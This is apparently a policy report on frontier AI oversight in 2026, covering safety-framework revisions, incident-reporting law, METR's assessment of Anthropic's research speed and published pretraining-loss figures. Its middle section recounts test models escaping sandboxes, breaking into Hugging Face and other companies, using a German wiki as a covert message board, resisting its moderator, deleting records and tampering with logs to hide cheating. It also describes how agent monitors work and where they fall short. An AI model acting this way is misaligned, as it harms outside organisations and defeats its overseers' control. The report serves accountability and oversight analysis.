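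One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, for example, concerned AI that would substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates" and gave no number. In announcing that version, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, so a company that finds a promise inconvenient can change the promise, provided it publishes the new text and a justification. The justification can give general reasons without listing what the company removed. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would largely supply that list. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest one.

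The new duty has not yet made companies noticeably more open. The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. This does not prove a violation, because SB 53 does not define when a change to a framework as a whole is material.

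The study has its own weaknesses. AI models did much of the classification, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. The models often disagreed with him about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu also measured what companies wrote about their promises, not whether they kept them. Nobody outside the governments concerned can study that properly while the internal-use summaries, incident reports and Model Reports remain confidential.

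### Whether the information can reach an international body

SB 53 allows the state to share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list includes no international body or foreign government. Access to internal-use summaries is more tightly restricted, to staff with a specific need to know. The UN's scientific panel can therefore use the published frameworks, the model reports and eventually the annual summaries, but it cannot obtain the confidential material unless the federal government chooses to pass on an incident report.

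Even sharing reports between American states needs new arrangements. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share its reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. The proposal covers only the states, but it shows that an existing confidential channel between authorities could carry AI reports.

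The EU's system is already international in one sense, because a single office collects reports on behalf of 27 countries. Article 78 of the AI Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The UN's scientific panel is not a regulator, so it could benefit only indirectly, for example if several governments pooled their incident data and published the totals.

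Companies could also send the UN's panel a copy of what they have already given the AI Office. Neither law forbids this, and preparing the copy would take almost no work. But the report would again be voluntary, and the companies with the worst results would have the least reason to send one.

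## AI models that broke into outside systems in 2026, and how the companies disclosed it

In 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Most of the tests measured how well a model could hack, but the testers meant the models to attack only practice targets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that no law required the companies to tell the public. The disclosures therefore give some idea of what companies report voluntarily when the news is bad.

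### OpenAI

In July OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which may have had no solution. The models were supposed to have no internet access except through an internal service that fetched software packages. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the answers.

In a separate case that had begun in the spring, OpenAI's agents had permission to read DseWiki, a small German site for programmers, but found a way to write to it and used it as a message board. Euronews (2026) reports more than 18,000 posts.

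| | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From spring, for two or three months |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection to its own tests on 20 July | OpenAI, then outside researchers |
| When the victim heard from OpenAI | 20 July | No public date found |
| When the authorities heard | No public date, though OpenAI says it contacted law enforcement | No public date found |
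| When the public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 4 September, from researchers and Reuters |
| What OpenAI left out at first | Warnings in May and June; access to four accounts on other services | The name of the site and the scale of the activity |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' role in the break-in on the day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it, without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server. They might well have identified the source on their own, so OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long.

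The earlier warnings took much longer to come out. OpenAI (2026) did not mention them in its first statement, on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the internal service as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. The timeline in the company's accompanying post omits this alert. OpenAI paused its hacking tests in early July, after the agents had overloaded the service, and resumed them on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

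OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the groups could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The company's own account is therefore the main public evidence on what staff knew in May and why nobody acted on it.

OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. In the Reuters story, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported that officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet.

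The August post had described this kind of behaviour during training, with agents leaving a note in "some external system" that other agents then found and used to collaborate. It gave a hypothetical example with an invented web address, but did not disclose that this had happened on a volunteer's website, or that it had happened thousands of times.

It is unclear whether anyone at the wiki noticed before late August. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody did. But SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* describes agents trying to stop a moderator from removing their posts, so someone had probably seen the posts without knowing where they came from.

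### Anthropic and the British government's test

Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by 24 July. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration.

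The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own test. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

| | First three incidents | Fourth incident | British test |
|---|---|---|---|
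| When it happened | The earliest in April | January | No public date found |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic, in August | The UK AI Security Institute |
| When the victims heard | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one of the three | By 9 September; no exact date | No public date found |
| When the authorities heard | No public date found | No public date found | The tester is a government body |
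| When the public heard | 30 July | 9 September | 4 August |
| What was left out at first | Victims' names; most of the transcripts; the deletion of records | Victims' names; an in-depth analysis | Anthropic's own analysis, still to come on 9 September |

Anthropic had reached two victims by 30 July, and neither had detected anything. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In another, four runs of the same test attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

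The July report was wrong or incomplete in several ways, and most of the corrections made Anthropic look worse. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, but in September it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Anthropic also disclosed, in a summary graphic, that the model in the four-run incident had deleted records. The July post had mentioned stolen credentials and database access, but no deletion.

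Anthropic also corrected the most reassuring finding from July, that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same test, the model usually continued the attack. The company now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic attributes the thin first analysis to its wish to disclose quickly. This was reasonable, since the victims needed to know that someone had their credentials, but a single report filed within days will often be wrong about the cause. Neither California's 15-day deadline nor the EU's shorter ones would have given Anthropic time for the later analysis that led it to revise its conclusion. A reporting system would therefore need to require a second report later.

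The fourth incident came to light because of an outside check. While assembling transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. It then extended its search far beyond its hacking tests, to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found no other incidents as serious, although it relied on one of the company's own models to recognise misconduct by others. Anthropic did publish how many records it had searched and how, so readers of the July post could have known that its "three incidents" came from one particular set of runs.

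### Meta and Google

Much less detail is available on the other two companies, Meta and Google. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third such case in recent weeks. Google's case followed in September, and The Indian Express reported it under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

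| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | No public date found | No public date found |
| Who noticed | Not established | Not established |
| When victims and authorities heard | No public date found | No public date found |
| When the public heard | 5 August | September |
| What is still missing | A dated account of the break-in and response | A dated account of the break-ins and response |

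A scientific panel could use such a confirmation to count incidents, but not to learn why the model left its test environment or how long the company took to notice.

### Why California's law did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

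The break-in caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the only category in the law that could have applied was the one for models that deceive their developers. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and KQED reads the exclusion as covering the test OpenAI was running.

That reading is open to question. ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception, and the first message board appeared during training in May, before that test. OpenAI also found that models had sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating, although it saw little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. The law also requires a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe, and the state could still have decided that none of this amounted to one. But it would have had to judge facts that only OpenAI had, most of which the company disclosed 16 days after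 Snow spoke.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that more work remained. He later compared it with SB 1047, his earlier bill, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," Wiener told Mission Local, because the bill gave the state several ways to act. Nobody can test this claim now, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time. His point about audits is stronger than his point about coverage, since an auditor might have asked about the warnings in May before anyone broke into Hugging Face.

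OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but on 21 August the company called for SB 53 to go further. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, and to strengthen security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company defines these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

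The Hugging Face break-in would fit that definition. The German wiki probably would not, because the agents filled a public site with posts and, as far as anyone has reported, took no confidential information from it. A model that took over part of its developer's own network, as OpenAI's agents also did in July, would not fit either. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the proposal might help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. That may be so, but the change would still close a gap. A more serious weakness is that the proposal, as quoted, asks for monitoring but does not say who would receive the results.

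California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. The investigation could give the state access to records that it can't get under SB 53. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### The European Commission's questions

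After the wiki case became public, members of the European Parliament urged the EU's AI Office to act rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, Euronews reported. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Despite the article's title, these were requests for information and not a formal investigation. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had not announced any by that date.

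Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover this kind of testing, because the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it fits the exclusion well.

There are also good arguments that the Act's exclusion does not apply. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model attacking a real company is in some sense being tested in those conditions. However, the Act seems to mean planned field trials, and these companies thought their tests were sealed off. A simpler argument is that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not just a research prototype. In addition, on act legal's reading, the duty to report incidents begins before release. If the exclusion did apply, the EU's reporting duty would be weakest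 for the newest models, about which outsiders know least.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach publicly one day after linking its models to it, within the EU code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, so if the limit applied, it would have had to report to the AI Office before its public disclosure. It is not publicly known whether either company filed such a report.

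### How much credit the companies deserve

Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence that a company will volunteer damaging facts. The law did not require Anthropic to tell the public, and the two victims it reached had noticed nothing, yet it published six days after finding the incidents. A company that cared only about fines and the chance of getting caught would probably have kept quiet. In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident and retracted an earlier explanation that had made it look better.

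Some of Anthropic's candour, though, may have come from expecting others to find out. OpenAI's announcement had drawn public interest to every large developer's tests, Anthropic depended on an outside firm that knew about its tests, and it was planning to give METR the transcripts. Anthropic could also expect less blame than OpenAI, because the first company to confess takes most of it.

OpenAI published a long and often embarrassing account of the Hugging Face incident, where the victim already had much of the evidence and, as Fortune (2026) described in July, the whole industry was pressing for details. It said nothing about its other case, the wiki, whose operator had no obvious way to identify the agents. This is roughly what the economics of self-reporting predicts. But OpenAI also volunteered some incidents that few outsiders could have traced. A day before the Hugging Face announcement,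 for example, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

The number of incidents remains unknown, and the way these came to light suggests that chance played a large part in their discovery. Hugging Face happened to detect an intrusion and disclosed it publicly. A few days later, OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, which led Anthropic to search its records back to January. If OpenAI's agents had broken into an organisation that noticed as little as the victims of Anthropic's models did, that search might have started much later. Near misses are even harder to count. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models had used "various sandboxing misconfigurations" without compromising any outside system, but it did not say how many times this had happened.

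In July, KQED cautioned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had had no similar incidents. Within about two months, two of those companies had confirmed break-ins by their models.

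## Anthropic's figures on its own pace, and METR's check of them

The break-ins of 2026 came to light partly because they left traces on other organisations' computers. A company that uses AI to speed up its own research leaves very few such traces, so outsiders depend heavily on what it chooses to report. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published three figures about this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of its AI research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Seven weeks later METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI development was actually progressing.

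Days before the figures came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that along with the figures, the company described its methods so that other developers could use them.

### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic sorts research tasks by how much of the work AI does, on a scale that Epoch AI proposed. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At the level just below AL5, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家,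 2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

Claude is therefore judging its own contribution. If it tends to overrate that contribution, the 26% figure is too high, and the separate grader may well share the bias. Outsiders could test this by regrading a random sample of the tasks. The rise since February is harder to attribute to bias, because a constant bias would have inflated the earlier figure too.

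A share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude finished that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Claude's help with the remaining tasks would add to this, but the index does not show how much. The index may also miss decisions that staff make in conversation and never write down, which are probably the ones where people still lead.

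### Who watches the agents

Anthropic uses two kinds of monitoring for the AI agents that work on its systems. The first checks actions before they happen and can block or change them. In August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000 in total. The second examines what agents have already done. IT之家 reports that this second check flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

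These numbers cover only what the monitors caught. A block rate of 0.002% could mean that a company's agents behave well or that its monitor misses most bad behaviour. To tell which, a reader would need to know how often the monitor stops forbidden actions planted by testers. Charnock and colleagues would have regulators ask something similar. People also see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so the system depends on software ranking them correctly.

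### Where the computing power goes

From 13 to 20 July, safety research took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. The share was about 12% within the part of that research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. They leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the computing power that runs its safety classifiers. The company also says that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to overall effort.

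One week is a short sample, so a large training run that started or ended during it could change the result considerably. Percentages can mislead over longer periods too. If a company tripled its research computing power and doubled the amount used for safety, safety's share would fall from 6% to 4%, even though safety researchers would have twice as much computing power.

Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is probably true of total computing power, but an inspector who confirmed the total would still have to decide which experiments count as safety research.

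Anthropic calls all three measurements prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*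 notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. The miscounted answer was a small error, but only someone with access to the survey results could have found it.

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests had become too easy to register further improvement.

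METR also read a private version of the August report, which put the speed-up just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public version could easily have thought the speed-up was well below two.

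In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What METR found in November

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's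 models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measures from pretraining, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. A published pretraining loss might let outsiders follow some of the pretraining measures themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa attributes this view to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. AP (2026) summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the uncertainty and the limit to well-specified tasks.

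The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
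| Estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would probably make the 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate without the scores of unreleased models, which had to come from Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

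### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He starts from a simple model of how researchers and experiments combine:

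software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In this model, a company could double its rate of progress either by multiplying its research labour, human or AI, by about 3.5 with computing power unchanged, or by doubling both labour and computing power. If it doubled both, only about half of the acceleration would be due to AI, even if AI had supplied all the extra labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, so some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI should be attributed to that spending. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since computing power that a company buys because AI has made its researchers faster is in a sense also an effect of AI.

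Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, draws a more dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Her reasoning has three steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, these have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
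2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is about ten times.

She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold boost. The match is weaker support than it looks, because METR had warned in May that staff surveys on this subject are rarely well calibrated.

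Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. She thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

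### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

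Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than companies usually give for commercial secrecy, because if AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, publishing a detailed account of how to achieve it could increase the danger. But the same argument would justify withholding nearly any informative evidence about research, and withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead.

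The risk that publication could help other developers is a much weaker argument against showing the evidence to governments in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined on 4 December for the same reason. In a letter sent that day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

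A reader without the hidden evidence can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up. The index indicates a speedup under every choice of analysis METR reports, and according to Byrne's letter, Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. The figure of two is less certain. Preferring it to 1.4 means relying largely on METR's reading of evidence that METR cannot show, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers have even less basis for accepting the 80% figure, because according to Cotra the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. They also cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters for whether the acceleration will continue.

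Anthropic's agreement carries some weight, but less than it would if agreeing went against the company's interests. Evidence of rapid progress supports Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, and it may also have appealed to investors while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Without METR's right to disclose the redactions, the public report would have looked like an argument from one index with a wide margin of error. Anthropic chose what to hide, so the visible evidence could be a skewed sample, but METR was free to state a conclusion that went beyond that evidence. The UN's scientific panel could therefore cite METR's estimate as an expert judgement with a stated range, but not as a result that its own members had examined.

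### On what terms evaluators get in

In September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said that they would welcome outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with an open letter on 18 September. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter set out these conditions:

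- evaluators have the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as the company's own assessors;
- they can speak to the board and other governing bodies;
- they are free to publish their results, and the company cannot retaliate;
- each company hosts several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

The evaluators were partly asking for conditions that would make their own work easier, but any auditor would want most of them. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which had begun a month earlier, met some of these conditions better than others. METR saw a great deal and could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence was published with them.

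Access to documents is also of limited use if employees are afraid to explain them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

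Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Even a legitimate rule about confidential data can be enforced in a way that frightens other staff. Whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee who gets a call from an evaluator now has a reason to hesitate. SB 53's whistleblower protection may not help much, because it does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators. Written permission to answer an evaluator's questions, given to staff before the work starts, would remove some of the doubt.

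### Public evidence or private audits

Some researchers doubt that verifying companies' claims should come first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before METR's assessment, Cotra argued that most of what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too imprecise to prove or disprove. Accountants can audit a company's books against accounting standards, but AI safety has no settled standard, so an evaluator who declares a company's practices adequate is mostly offering an opinion. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from one another's methods, outside scientists could help set standards, and readers could judge how good the evaluators were.

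Cotra accepts that companies will redact some trade secrets, and points to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as a fairly successful example. She thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the events about as well as she could. The November assessment did not meet this standard. Cotra had to work from the public version, and her conclusion about the 80% depends on colleagues' reasons that she has not seen.

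Publishing evidence does not guarantee that companies act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or model change that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

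The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies ignore evaluators, because a company that fixed a problem without saying so would count as not having responded. Readers cannot distinguish such companies from those that did nothing, but they could if a rule required companies to answer each serious finding in writing, even if only to reject it.

*Frontier AI auditing*, a 2026 proposal, aims to make private checks easier to interpret. It defines an audit as verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices, with secure access to non-public information. Each audit would carry an AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicating how much confidence its findings deserve. The proposal sets AAL-1 as the minimum and calls for leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. It also recommends continuous monitoring, along with cooling-off periods and limits on financial dependence to keep auditors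 independent of the companies they examine.

Readers could learn from such a label how thorough METR's work at Anthropic had been, without seeing secrets. It would not answer Cotra's objection, since an auditor with excellent access can still lack an agreed way to interpret what it finds. The proposal's "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, might help more. If it could read the redacted evidence, it could check whether METR's estimates of two and 80% were reasonable and publish its conclusion.

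## Published figures on training, and how computing power could be checked

METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on measurements from pretraining, the first stage of training, that readers could not see. Within a month, OpenAI and Anthropic both published a measurement of this kind. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less computing power to train than outsiders had estimated.

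### What the loss figures show

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. To measure the loss, the company gives the model text that it has not seen before and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

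Here N is the number of tokens in the text. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is the same measurement without the logarithm.

Pachocki argued that the abilities of modern AI come mostly from this training in prediction, so companies should track it with a common measure. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He also proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

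OpenAI's figures give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

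*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as predicting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki does not know what they will be. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reduce its loss from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. A company's own code is also a narrow kind of text, so the loss might have fallen less on ordinary prose.

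Anthropic's curve became steeper in 2026 as well. The table gives some values from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
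| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The last three rows are the most useful for international monitoring, because outsiders otherwise learn little about internal use. Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss is the most capable one that Anthropic uses internally. A scientific panel can now cite that model's lead over the best released one, which is 6.9 points on the index. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code would have made that figure public.

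### Why the two curves cannot be compared

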